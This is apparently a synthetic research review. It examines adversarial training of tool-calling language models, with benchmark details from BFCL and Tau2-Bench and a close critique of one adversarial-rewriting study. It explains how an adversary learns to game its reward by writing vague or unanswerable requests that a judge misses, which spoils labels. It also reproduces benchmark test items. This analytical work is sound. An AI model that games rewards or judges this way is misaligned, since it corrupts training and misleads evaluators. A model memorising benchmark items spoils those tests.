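# Adversarial training of tool-using language models and its transfer to unseen tasks

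## Tool-calling models, adversarial training and the question of transfer

A language model produces only text, so to look up an order or change a flight it writes tool calls. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and gives its argument values, and an ordinary program carries it out. Models make mistakes in these calls, and adversarial training is one way to reduce them. A second model, the adversary, is rewarded for writing requests that the tool-calling model gets wrong, and the tool-calling model then trains on those requests. Whether this training also helps with requests the adversary did not write is an open question. It matters to anyone who deploys such a model, because real users' requests involve tools, subjects and phrasings that training did not cover.

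### One tool call from start to finish

Before the conversation begins, a developer puts a description of each available tool into the model's prompt. *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (2025) calls this collection a toolkit and notes that the descriptions often come in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. For an unfamiliar tool, that text is all the model has to go on about the API, meaning the tool's name, description, parameters and behaviour. Here, trimmed and with the descriptions reworded, is the schema of a test item that appears in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, the manual for one implementation of a benchmark that comes up again below:

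```json
{
  "name": "calc_binomial_probability",
  "parameters": {
    "n": {"type": "integer", "description": "How many trials there are."},
    "k": {"type": "integer", "description": "How many of them succeed."},
    "p": {"type": "float", "description": "Chance that any one trial succeeds."}
  },
  "required": ["n", "k", "p"]
}
```

Suppose a user asks, "I have a bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If I flip it 20 times, what's the chance of exactly five heads?" The correct call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. A program parses the call, runs the function and puts the result (about 0.0013) back into the prompt. The model then writes a sentence for the user.

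The model can pick the wrong tool, such as a function for the normal distribution, or pick the right tool and fill in the wrong arguments. A type check won't catch a wrong value like `p=60`, because it is a valid float. When a task takes several calls, the model can make reasonable calls in the wrong sequence, for example by issuing a refund before looking up whether the order qualifies. Some requests can't be served by any available tool. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a documentation page for an evaluation toolkit, reproduces an item in which the user wants the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5, but the only tool computes body mass index from weight and height. The correct output is no call, though the word "height", which occurs in both the request and the tool, is presumably meant to mislead the model.

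Models make further errors in long conversations. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists selecting the wrong item, omitting an action that changes state (the model finds the order but never cancels it), breaching company policy, stopping too early and failing to identify the user.

### Two ways to train, and the adversarial loop

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of a request x and a reference answer ŷ. It adjusts the model's weights to make the reference answers more probable, by minimising the average of −log π(ŷ | x), where π is the probability the model assigns. The method is direct and teaches call formats quickly. But, as Wang and colleagues point out, the model imitates somebody else's behaviour and gets no practice in the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

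In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and receives a reward, for instance 1 if the call matches the reference and −1 if it does not. Training raises the probability of answers that scored well, to maximise the expected reward. The model learns from its own errors, but only from those that the training tasks provoke. If it solves a task on every attempt, or on none, all attempts earn the same reward and it learns very little. As the model improves, a task set that was once suitably difficult may become too easy, so that most of the computation used on it is wasted.

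Adversarial training is a response to that problem. The experimenter freezes the tool-calling model and has the adversary write requests, normally by rewriting a starting set of labelled requests, called seed data. A validity filter removes requests that nobody could answer or that no longer match their reference answer. Without it, the adversary can succeed by writing nonsense. The tool-calling model then trains, by either method, on the valid requests it failed. The search starts again against the improved model, since training may have fixed old weaknesses and created new ones. Guo, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weaknesses in Function Call Models via Reinforcement Learning*, ran two rounds of such a loop under a zero-sum reward, in which the tool-calling model loses whatever the adversary gains.

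SENTINEL is closely related to adversarial training and has much the same aim. In its loop, one model reads transcripts of failed attempts and summarises the recurring errors, and another writes new tasks that target them. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the loop does not reward the task writer for causing failures, so strictly speaking it has no adversary.

### Three results that look alike

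This section examines whether failures found by a self-generated adversary teach a model something that holds on tasks the adversary never produced. A model that fails on `p=60` could learn to check every argument against its description, which would help it with any tool. It could instead learn that percentages in questions about coins need dividing by 100, which would remove the error from the training data equally well.

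A drop in errors on the adversary's own requests is weak evidence of transfer, because almost any training that works at all will produce it, whether the model has learned a general habit or only a narrow fix for those requests. The drop is still worth measuring, since its absence would show that something in the training has broken.

A higher score on a public benchmark is better evidence but harder to interpret. The benchmark's tools may resemble those in the seed data, or the model may have improved only at producing the expected output format. Developers also tend to watch a public score while they choose settings and decide when to stop training, and a test used this way is no longer held out (kept separate from training and from every choice made during it). In SENTINEL's main result, a model with 4 billion parameters went from solving 66.4% of tasks at the first attempt to 74.9% on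 the retail part of Tau2-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. That is a useful gain, and larger than the one from reinforcement learning on general synthetic tasks. But the training errors that Wang and colleagues use as illustrations are confusing similar product variants and leaving an order uncancelled, both of which are retail errors. The model probably got better at retail tasks, and the score doesn't measure how it would do in another domain, such as banking.

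To show that adversarial training transfers, an experiment must find gains on tasks known to be new to the model. The experimenter needs to decide before training which tools, subjects or wordings to withhold, check that the seed data contains nothing like them, and score the withheld tasks only once, at the end. Even then, the gains could come entirely from the extra training data rather than the adversary, so the experiment also needs a comparison run without an adversary.

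### What "new" can mean

New tasks can be new in at least three respects, and a model may cope with one and fail at another.

An API is new if no tool in training had the same interface, even if the subject is familiar. For example, a model trained on `calc_binomial_probability` might be given `binom_pmf(successes, trials, prob)`, which computes the same probability but has a different name and takes differently named parameters in a different order. To call it correctly, the model has to follow the tool's description instead of repeating the call it learned in training.

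A domain is new when its subject area, with its records, rules and procedures, was absent from training. For example, a model trained to handle returns for an online shop faces a new domain when it has to restore a customer's mobile data. It nearly always faces new APIs as well, so either the domain or the APIs could cause a poor result. Testing the model on new APIs within the old domain separates the two causes.

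Phrasing is new when the tools and domain stay the same but the user words the request in a way that training did not cover. "Twenty flips, 60/40 coin, odds of five heads on the nose?" requires the same call as the tidy version above. Of the three, this looks like the easiest for an adversary that rewrites requests, because it generates new phrasings directly. It is also the easiest to overrate, because the adversary's rewrites share a style, while real users write in thousands of different styles.

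A new type of failure can occur in any domain, even one used in training. For example, a model's training may have included incorrect tool-call arguments in every domain but no requests that it had to decline.

### The transfer ratio

A raw gain on new tasks is hard to interpret without knowing how much gain was there to be had. The transfer ratio supplies that scale. It needs two training runs from the same baseline model, one with the class of tasks left out and one with it included:

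transfer ratio = (score without the class − baseline) ÷ (score with the class − baseline)

In an invented example, a model makes correct calls on 50% of calendar tasks. Adversarial training on everything except calendar tools raises this to 58%, while the same amount of training with calendar tools included raises it from 50% to 70%. The ratio of the two gains is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4, so training without calendar tools produced two fifths of the improvement that training with them did. A ratio near 1 would mean that leaving calendar tools out made almost no difference, and a negative ratio would mean that training on other tools made the model worse at calendar tasks. Both runs must be tested on the same items, and the run that includes calendar tools must train on calendar tasks that aren't in the test, or the denominator would measure how well the model memorized the test items.

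The ratio is less precise than it looks. With 200 test items, each of those scores has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the 8-point gain has a standard error of about 5 points if the two scores are treated as independent. Lowering or raising the numerator by 5 points gives a ratio of 0.15 or 0.65. (Comparing results item by item on the same tasks usually gives a smaller standard error.) When the denominator is small, say 2 points, the ratio is close to meaningless, and it is more honest to report the two gains separately. A good ratio also doesn't show that the adversary was responsible, because training on randomly varied requests might have reached 0.4 too.

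### The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard

Many of the scores in this literature come from two public benchmarks. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, a test built from functions and prompts that experts curated or users contributed. Its basic scoring method parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured form of the code, and compares the tool name and arguments with the reference. This doesn't require running the function, so it is easy to cover thousands of functions.

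Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the maintainers' package page, describes four versions of the benchmark. Version 1 covered single requests, version 2 added "live" data from companies and open-source contributors, and version 3 added conversations of several turns. Version 4, which Gorilla announced on 17 July 2025, added web search, memory and sensitivity to prompt format. EvalScope lists 5,106 items in 22 categories, based on the October 2025 package release. The maintainers have since published release 2026.3.23, so the counts are worth checking before use.

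| Group | Items in each category | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Single turn, curated | simple_python 400, simple_java 100, simple_javascript 50, multiple 200, parallel 200, parallel_multiple 200 | 1,150 |
| Single turn, live | live_simple 258, live_multiple 1,053, live_parallel 16, live_parallel_multiple 24 | 1,351 |
| Whether to call at all | irrelevance 240, live_irrelevance 884, live_relevance 16 | 1,140 |
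| Multi-turn | base 200, miss_func 200, miss_param 200, long_context 200 | 800 |
| Web search | base 100, no_snippet 100 | 200 |
| Memory | kv 155, vector 155, rec_sum 155 | 465 |

In the "multiple" categories, the model chooses among several tools, and in the "parallel" categories, a single request needs several calls. In "miss_func", a tool the task needs is missing, and in "miss_param", the user has left out a required value.

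Some of these categories are too small to support firm conclusions. One item in live_parallel or live_relevance is worth 6.25 percentage points, though EvalScope says the final score leaves out live_relevance. The three memory categories very probably put the same 155 questions to three kinds of memory store, since their prompt lengths are identical to two decimal places. The list has no separate category for format sensitivity, although that is an announced part of version 4. Gorilla warns that the software counts any category the tester did not run as zero, which can distort summary scores. Category scores are better evidence for a claim about transfer. The 1,124 irrelevance items give a model credit for not calling a tool, so a model that training has made more cautious can gain there while doing worse on requests it should serve.

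BFCL tests most models on unfamiliar functions, and its live categories come closest to the new APIs that real users work with. But the benchmark does not check whether its functions overlap with a model's training data, so anyone who uses it to claim transfer to unseen functions has to check that separately.

### Tau2-Bench

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests models on whole conversations. The model gets a company policy, a database and a set of tools, and a second language model plays the customer. In an airline task printed in EvalScope's *τ³-bench*, the customer wants to cancel a reservation, perhaps too late, and is instructed to claim, if the agent refuses, that she was told she didn't need insurance. The agent should refuse, and the list of expected tool calls is empty. Depending on the domain, success means that the database ends in the right state, that conditions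 such as "service connected" hold, or that the agent gave the customer certain information.

The original release had 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks. The telecom tasks came from a set of 2,285 that a program built by combining smaller faults. In telecom, the simulated customer also has tools, 30 of them, and must toggle airplane mode or restart the phone when the agent asks. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released its successor, *𝜏³-Bench*, on 18 March 2026, adding voice conversations, a banking domain and corrections to the older tasks. EvalScope counts 375 tasks in that version: 50 airline, 114 retail, 114 telecom and 97 banking.

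Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page on the first-generation airline set lists known faults in 24 of its 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Barres and colleagues also found critical errors by the simulated customers in 12% of retail conversations and 6% of telecom ones. Scores from before and after the March 2026 fixes are therefore not safely comparable, and researchers running a training experiment should rerun the baseline on whichever version they use.

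The larger worry is that small task counts make scores imprecise. When Inspect Evals' *Tau2* ran GPT-5 once through each domain, the airline score was 58.0% with a standard error of 7.1 points, so a real improvement of 5 points could easily go undetected. The standard errors for retail and telecom were smaller, at 3.6 and 2.3 points. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best models have little room to improve. Saturation matters less for training experiments on small models, which can start as low as the 66.4% in SENTINEL.

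Banking is the most interesting addition for studying transfer. Many of its tools are missing from the prompt, and the agent has to find them in a knowledge base of 698 documents and unlock them before use. This is close to a pure test of working with an unfamiliar API. At release, the best model Sierra tried solved about 25% of the tasks, and 40% when it was given the right documents. Separate domains also make it easy to train on retail and test on telecom or banking. However, there are only four domains, and a result that holds across all of them could easily fail to hold in a fifth.

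## Training a query writer to find a tool-calling model's errors

Guo and colleagues at Tongji University and ByteDance argue that human annotators tend to write the same few kinds of request for training data, and that a language model generating requests in bulk doesn't aim them at the tool-calling model's errors. So they trained an adversary to write the requests.

After two rounds of training on the adversary's rewrites, the three smaller tool-calling models scored 1.6 to 2.6 points higher on BFCL than after training on the same number of ordinary rewrites. The largest model showed no difference. How much of the gain is transfer depends on details of the method, because the adversary earns reward for rewriting a query so that its label is no longer correct, as well as for finding a weakness in the model.

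### From a seed request to a reward

The seed data for the first round is an internal collection of about 1,700 requests, which people labelled by hand with the correct calls to real tools. The adversary is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family. It receives a seed request along with the correct call and rewrites the request. Guo and colleagues preferred rewriting to free invention because every seed brings a reference answer with it, because the seeds are already varied, and because they could then control the mix of request types. (An adversary left to itself might write nothing but requests that no tool can serve.)

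The drawback of this method is its narrow search. The adversary changes only the wording of queries, while the tools, their descriptions and the correct calls stay the same. It never presents an unfamiliar API, so any gain on new APIs has to come from practice with harder queries for familiar ones.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks the validity of each rewrite in two stages. It first answers the rewritten request without writing out any reasoning, and a program compares the name of the tool it picks with the name in the reference answer. A mismatch suggests that the rewrite changed the request's meaning. If the names match, Qwen3-32B reasons at length about whether the rewrite has lost key details and whether a user could plausibly have sent it. This second stage is needed partly because the adversary sometimes wrote as the assistant, which could lead the tool-calling model to respond as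 the user. The first stage makes too many mistakes to be used alone, but it runs first because the second is slow.

The tool-calling model answers the rewrite too. The adversary earns +1 if the judge accepted the rewrite and the tool-calling model's answer differs from the reference, and −1 in every other case. The table sets this beside the tool-calling model's own reward for matching the reference:

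| Judge's verdict | Tool-calling model's answer | Adversary | Tool-calling model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | matches the reference | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Accepted | differs | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rejected | matches the reference | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Rejected | differs | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Guo and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum game, which is true for every request the judge accepts. When the judge rejects a request that the tool-calling model also gets wrong, both models lose. This exception should not affect the tool-calling model, which isn't supposed to train on rejected requests. Guo and colleagues train the two models in turn, which they consider more stable than training both at once.

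If the judge accepts a fraction *a* of the rewrites, and the tool-calling model fails on a fraction *f* of those, the adversary's average reward is 2*af* − 1. With *a* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.25, for example, it is −0.6. The adversary can raise its reward by writing more acceptable requests or harder ones. A request that the model fails nine times out of ten earns a higher average reward than one it fails half the time. Under a reward that limits difficulty, the easier request would earn more.

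### Keeping the rewrites varied

An adversary that finds one successful trick will tend to repeat it, and five thousand copies of one trick make a poor training set. To discourage this, Guo and colleagues add a diversity term. An embedding model turns each rewrite into a vector **v** that represents its meaning, and the adversary's objective becomes

average reward + α × average of (1 − cos(**v**ᵢ, **v**ⱼ)) over all pairs of rewrites in the batch

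The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. With α set to 0.05, going from a batch of identical rewrites to a batch of unrelated ones adds 0.05 to the objective. Raising the adversary's success rate by 2.5 percentage points would add as much, so the term rewards variety only weakly. It also probably measures variety of subject better than variety of error, because a rewrite about flights and a rewrite about spreadsheets have distant embeddings even when both rely on the same trick. Guo and colleagues report no run without the term, so its effect is unknown.

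They also stop the adversary's training early, when the average reward changes by less than 0.2 from one step to the next within a window of 10 steps. The reward ranges from −1 to +1, so a change of 0.2 means a change of 10 percentage points in the share of successful rewrites. An adversary that was still improving by 3 points at every step would therefore meet this criterion. This fits the goal of collecting varied failures while the adversary explores, before it settles on a pattern.

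Since the failures come from the whole run, some date from the first few steps, when the adversary was still close to an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. An untrained rewriter, followed by a program that discards every request the tool-calling model gets right, might produce a similar training set with much less compute. Guo and colleagues didn't try that comparison, which would help show what adversarial training contributes.

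Anyone reproducing the method will also find that the main text and the step-by-step algorithm disagree about which rewrites to train on. The main text describes collecting the tool-calling model's failures. But the algorithm, right after computing the adversary's reward, adds the rewrites "with negative rewards" to the training set. Under the reward equation, those are the rewrites that the judge rejected or that the tool-calling model answered correctly, which is everything except the failures. This is most likely a slip, perhaps because a failure does give the tool-calling model a negative reward. Following the algorithm literally would train the model on requests it already answers correctly and on rewrites the judge rejected. The algorithm also updates the adversary using only the reward objective, without the diversity term.

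### When the rewrite changes the right answer

Every rewrite inherits the reference answer of its seed. Suppose that a seed reads "Book a table for four people at Rosa's, Friday at 7 pm", with this reference:

`book_table(restaurant="Rosa's", day="Friday", time="19:00", party_size=4)`

The adversary rewrites it as "Can you get us into Rosa's on Friday at seven? It's the family, and maybe Tom." The judge picks `book_table` and guesses a party size of 5. Only the tool name counts at this stage, so the rewrite passes. In the second stage, the judge looks for missing details. The rewrite could pass or fail here, because the message indicates who may come but gives no exact number. This example assumes that it passes.

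If the rewritten request omits the party size, a careful tool-calling model would ask how many people to book for. That should not count as a failure, because the request no longer determines the reference answer. But the response differs from the stored answer, so the adversary receives a reward of +1 and the rewrite enters the training set with `party_size=4` still attached. Supervised fine-tuning on this example makes the model more likely to write 4 when nobody has mentioned the party size. In reinforcement learning, the model loses a point for asking and gains one for guessing 4. Both methods train the model to make up arguments, and the adversary learns to write vague requests.

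Guo and colleagues compare only tool names in the first stage because, they write, arguments can be complicated and several values may be correct, so a looser check gives the adversary more room to find weaknesses. But the test for failure compares the tool-calling model's whole answer with a single stored answer, and several values may be correct there too. If the stored answer is "19:00" and "7 PM" is just as good, a model that writes "7 PM" has made no mistake. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they handle equivalent values in this comparison. BFCL's answer key lists alternatives. In a triangle-area item printed in EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, for example, the unit may be "units" or absent.

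Even a small share of wrong labels can do damage, because selecting for failures concentrates them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accepted rewrites have labels that no longer fit, and the model "fails" all 50. If it also fails 20% of the 950 with correct labels, that adds 190 real errors, and about a fifth of the training set has wrong labels. A stronger model that fails only 5% of the 950 adds 48 real errors, which raises the share of wrong labels to about half. These numbers are invented, and Guo and colleagues report no human check of accepted rewrites that would supply real ones. Whatever the exact figures, though, the share of wrong labels rises as the tool-calling model improves.

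A partial remedy would take very little extra work. The judge writes a complete call in the first stage, including its arguments, so a program could compare those arguments with the reference and send disagreements for a second review. *LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) builds a related check into a training loop that generates new tasks from a model's errors but has no adversary. Whenever the tool-calling model's answer differs from the label, a judge compares the two and decides whether the answer is wrong, the label is wrong, both are right or both are wrong. If only the label is wrong, LoopTool replaces it with the model's answer, and if both are wrong, it discards the example.

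The judge in LoopTool is Qwen3-32B, which Guo and colleagues also used. When Zhang and colleagues switched the check off and treated every mismatch as the model's fault, BFCL accuracy fell from 73.00% to 71.30% in the second iteration and from 74.34% to 72.61% in the third. Their label errors came from automatic annotation rather than rewriting, so the figures don't carry over directly. Still, the loss of 1.7 points in each iteration is about as large as the advantage Guo and colleagues found for their adversary.

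### Two rounds with four models

For the second round, Guo and colleagues added 300 seed requests that each need several calls at once, taken from the public dataset xlam-function-calling-60k. They call this curriculum learning because the early training concentrates on requests that need one call and the later training adds requests that need more.

Guo and colleagues' most useful comparison is with ordinary rewriting, in which a language model rewrote the same seeds without any reinforcement learning. In each round, the tool-calling model trained on the seeds plus about 5,100 rewrites, either from this model or from the adversary. Because the amounts match, a gain can't be due merely to the adversary supplying more data, but other explanations remain possible. Guo and colleagues don't name the model that wrote the ordinary rewrites, and they don't mention passing its output through the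 judge or keeping only the failures. If they did neither, the two training sets differ in filtering and selection as well as in the adversary's training.

The table gives overall BFCL accuracy in percent after the second round of reinforcement learning.

| Tool-calling model | Before training | Ordinary rewrites | Adversarial rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.27 | 42.60 | 44.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.82 | 47.26 | 49.87 |
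| Qwen3-4B | 52.18 | 50.96 | 52.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.64 | 52.96 | 52.89 |

The two smallest models gained 5 to 6 points over their starting scores, but training on ordinary rewrites also produced more than half of that gain. On the 4B model (4 billion parameters), adversarial rewrites did little more than prevent a drop in score, and the 8B model scored lower after training with either kind of rewrite than it did before.

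The scores in the table can be compared fairly only with each other. Guo and colleagues tested models in prompt mode, where the tool descriptions and the calls are plain text, and switched off written reasoning to keep responses fast. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the models' developer, gives 57.6% for the 4B model and 60.2% for the 8B model, also without reasoning. Both scores are about 5 points above the starting scores in the table, without any adversarial training.

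Supervised fine-tuning, which Guo and colleagues tried only on the 0.6B model, gave much weaker results. Updating all the weights on adversarial rewrites left the model at 34.94%, more than 4 points below where it started. With LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, the model reached 41.77% after one round but fell to 39.41% after two, about the same as with no training. They attribute the poor results of full fine-tuning to overfitting. Wrong reference answers could also have contributed, since fine-tuning trains the model to copy them.

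On the 0.6B model, however, adversarial rewrites finished 1.4 to 1.6 points ahead of ordinary ones under all three training methods, which is stronger evidence for the adversary than one good score would be. But after the first round, ordinary rewrites were ahead in four of the paper's six comparisons, once by more than 7 points.

### The cost in unnecessary calls

The 0.6B model improved, but it became worse at declining requests that no available tool could serve. It correctly declined 90.35% of them before training and 75.09% after two rounds of adversarial training by reinforcement learning, making unwarranted calls on the rest. Guo and colleagues explain that an untrained model tends to refuse all sorts of requests, which happens to be correct when no tool fits.

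Their explanation is plausible, and the adversary does not seem to be the cause, because ordinary rewrites lowered the same score even further, to 72.36%. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a similar fall after plain supervised fine-tuning, from 88.8% to 75.0% on BFCL's curated requests and from 81.1% to 74.4% on its live ones. It also reports the reverse after fine-tuning on an uncleaned version of the data, when accuracy on the curated requests that do need a call fell by 57 points and the score for declining rose by 7.

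The larger models initially declined much less often, and two of them improved. All four started between 56% and 90% and ended between 70% and 75% after adversarial training. The training seems to move every model towards the same readiness to call tools, perhaps set by the share of unanswerable requests in the seed data. A developer who wants a more cautious model could probably adjust that share.

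### Why the 8B model did not improve

Guo and colleagues offer three reasons. A strong tool-calling model makes fewer real errors, so a larger proportion of the adversary's successes are bad rewrites that the judge wrongly accepted. A 7B adversary may be too small to challenge an 8B model. And a stronger tool-calling model requires a stricter judge than Qwen3-32B. They didn't test any of these reasons by counting the bad rewrites or by trying a larger adversary or another judge.

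The worry about bad rewrites is the most convincing, since it matches what the arithmetic of spoiled labels predicts. The judge's size seems a less likely cause, because Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and their model improved from 65.19% to 74.93% on BFCL. They had 28,000 seed examples, including multi-turn conversations, so the experiments differ in much more than the judge. But the result shows that an 8B model had plenty left to learn, and that this judge can support the learning when it also checks the labels.

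Another possible reason lies in the benchmark's multi-turn conversations, for which Guo and colleagues report no scores. Rough scores can be worked out from the ones they do report, because in the sample output in EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, the overall score is the mean of the scores for curated single requests, live single requests and multi-turn conversations. The estimate assumes that unanswerable requests count for a fifth of the curated score, a weighting that reproduces the overall scores in the leaderboard printed by Zhang and colleagues to within about half a point. On that assumption, the 8B model got about 8% of the multi-turn tasks right before training and about 2% after it, with either kind of rewrite.

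If that estimate is about right, roughly 2 of the 2.7 points that the 8B model lost came from multi-turn conversations. Training on one rewritten request at a time may have made the model worse at conversations, in which case a bigger adversary or a stricter judge would not have helped. By the same estimate, the smaller models could do almost no multi-turn tasks before this training, so their scores on those tasks could not fall much.

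### The dip after the first round

Most of the models got worse before they got better. The table shows results for the adversarial runs in both rounds, with BFCL's curated ("non-live") requests separated from its live ones.

| Tool-calling model | Non-live: before, round 1, round 2 | Live: before, round 1, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 56.73, 53.58, 69.10 | 53.93, 59.53, 61.84 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.02, 41.46, 80.38 | 55.89, 66.64, 69.21 |
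| Qwen3-4B | 87.33, 69.67, 86.15 | 68.41, 75.43, 72.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.90, 60.98, 87.52 | 73.88, 72.50, 72.99 |

The 3B model lost nearly half of its score on curated requests while gaining almost 11 points on live ones. Guo and colleagues suggest that after one round the models had not yet fully fitted the data, and they take the recovery as a sign that training in several stages is important. But if the model had only needed more training, it should have been mediocre on both kinds of request.

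More likely, the models lost the ability to make several calls at once. The first round concentrated on requests that need a single call. The arithmetic of EvalScope's sample output implies that requests needing parallel calls make up two of the four equally weighted categories in the non-live score, so a model that stopped making parallel calls would lose about half its points there. Only 40 of the 1,351 live requests need parallel calls, so the loss would hardly show in the live score. The second round added 300 parallel examples, and the non-live scores recovered. Ordinary rewrites produced the same kind of dip on the 3B and 4B models, though not on the other two. Guo and colleagues don't publish the scores for each category that would settle the question.

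On the 3B model, adversarial rewrites beat ordinary ones by 12.6 points on curated requests and lost by 1.1 points on live ones. Their overall advantage of 2.61 points, the largest in the study, therefore comes entirely from the curated requests, where relearning parallel calls counts most. Any gain from relearning that skill through examples of it is not transfer.

### How much of the gain is transfer

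The training tools and the test tools come from different places, as a study of transfer requires. Most of the seeds use internal tools, and BFCL's functions are public, so a typical test item probably involves an API the model did not see in the adversarial training. But Guo and colleagues didn't measure the overlap. An internal tool for weather forecasts or restaurant bookings could have almost the same parameters as one in BFCL, and the 300 added examples are themselves public. They also don't split the results by how much each test item differs from the seeds, so the scores don't show whether the model improved on tools in general or only on familiar-looking ones.

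The live requests are the closest thing to such a split. *STAR* (2026), a study of very small tool-calling models, notes that models trained on public data may have met BFCL's curated part already, a problem that the live part is meant to reduce. In percent, after two rounds of reinforcement learning, live accuracy was:

| Tool-calling model | Before training | Ordinary rewrites | Adversarial rewrites | Added by the adversary |
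|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.93 | 61.35 | 61.84 | +0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.89 | 70.32 | 69.21 | −1.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.41 | 69.57 | 72.90 | +3.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.88 | 72.63 | 72.99 | +0.36 |

The two smallest models improved by 8 and 13 points on live requests with adversarial rewrites, and this probably includes some transfer to new tools. Hardly any of the improvement depends on the adversary, since ordinary rewrites gave gains of 7 and 14 points. Training on the seeds alone might have done as well, but no run tested this. The 4B model is the exception, and it is the study's best evidence that an adversary can help a model with tools the adversary never wrote about.

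One exception among four models could easily be luck, and Guo and colleagues report a single run of each experiment. *TOUMAII* (2026), which introduces a large dataset for training tool-calling models, gives an idea of how much single runs can differ. Eight versions of one model, each trained on a different slice of 50,000 examples, scored between 35.63% and 37.58% overall on the newer BFCL version 4. Some of that spread of almost 2 points may come from differences between the source datasets, but the adversary's overall advantages of 1.61, 1.92 and 2.61 points are about the same size. Repeating runs is practical at this scale, and *SLCA-GRPO* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for tool calls on 3B and 8B models, reports the average and spread of three runs.

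BFCL was also not fully held out. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning for the three larger models because it had given the steadiest BFCL results on the 0.6B model. This problem is mild and affects both kinds of rewrite equally. More seriously, they never report how often the finished models fail on fresh rewrites from the adversary, so readers can't tell whether the 8B model learned to resist the adversary but the skill didn't transfer, or never learned to resist it.

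The relevance detection scores, which measure whether a model makes a call when one is appropriate, deserve the least weight. Guo and colleagues count higher relevance scores as a benefit of adversarial data under both kinds of supervised fine-tuning. All of their relevance scores are multiples of one eighteenth (such as 66.67%, 72.22% and 77.78%), which fits the 18 items that EvalScope lists for this category. With LoRA, the benefit after two rounds is a score of 88.89% rather than 83.33%, which amounts to one more request answered with a call.

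## Choosing a reward that yields useful tasks

Guo and colleagues' adversary earned the same +1 for a spoiled request that the judge missed as for a request that exposed a real weakness. Their validity filter catches many spoiled requests, but the reward still gives the adversary an incentive to write them. Other researchers have changed or replaced this reward. Some give rewards for tasks of medium difficulty, some diagnose the model's failures and write tasks about them, and some give rewards only for tasks that a stronger model can solve.

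### Why a zero-sum reward favours unanswerable requests

If the adversary gets +1 when the tool-calling model fails and −1 when it succeeds, its reward is highest for requests that the model always gets wrong. Answerable requests rarely fail every time, because a model that samples its answers will sometimes succeed even on a hard one. Leaving out a necessary detail easily produces a request that does. Deleting "for four people" from a restaurant booking is also much easier to learn than finding a phrasing that the model misreads, so the adversary will tend to learn the deletion first.

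An adversary rewarded for lowering another agent's reward can make the task impossible, a problem that predates tool-calling models. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained such an adversary to apply forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. They limited the forces at first and raised the limit over 300 rounds. At full strength the adversary could make the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. In a maze, an adversary with the same aim would be rewarded for walling off the goal.

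A validity filter reduces the problem, but only while the tool-calling model is weak. Suppose the judge accepts every answerable request and catches a fraction c of unanswerable ones, and the tool-calling model "fails" every unanswerable request. On average, an unanswerable request then earns 1 − 2c, and an answerable request that the model fails with probability f earns 2f − 1. The unanswerable request earns more whenever f is below 1 − c. If the judge catches 90% of unanswerable requests, the adversary earns more from answerable requests only while it can find some that the model fails more than 10% of the time. The adversary can also learn which kinds of unanswerable request the judge misses, which lowers c.

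Other zero-sum systems add different safeguards. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) penalises the adversary for drifting too far from the original language model, since it might otherwise produce meaningless text. This keeps requests readable, but they can still lack a needed detail, such as a party size. *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains models to answer questions by searching, requires that the model can answer each question correctly when given the retrieved documents. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) makes tool-use tasks deliberately harder and similarly requires a simulated run with hints to earn full marks. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), the task writer explores the tools first and must supply a program that checks the answer.

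A successful run is better evidence that a task is possible than the opinion of a judge who has only read the task. But if the model had hints, its success doesn't show that the request alone determines the answer. For example, if the request omits the party size but the hint mentions four people, the model will book for four, and the incomplete request will pass.

### Rewarding middling difficulty

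*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts an adversary and a tool-calling model as copies of the same small language model and uses no human-written tasks. The adversary writes the request, a list of available tools and the correct call. It is only partly an adversary, because it earns no difficulty reward for tasks the tool-calling model always fails.

To measure difficulty, the tool-calling model attempts each task eight times. Let s be the share of attempts that match the adversary's reference call. The difficulty reward is

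- 0 if no attempt matches,
- 1 if s lies between 0.25 and 0.75,
- exp(−d² ÷ (2 × 0.12²)) otherwise, where d is the distance from s to the nearer edge of that band.

With one match in eight, for example, s is 0.125 and d is 0.125, so the reward is exp(−0.54), or about 0.58.

*CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common alternative, a reward of 1 − s when some attempts succeed and some fail. The table compares the three rewards.

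| Correct attempts out of 8 | Zero-sum | 1 − s, if results are mixed | Tool-R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.75 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 2 | +0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
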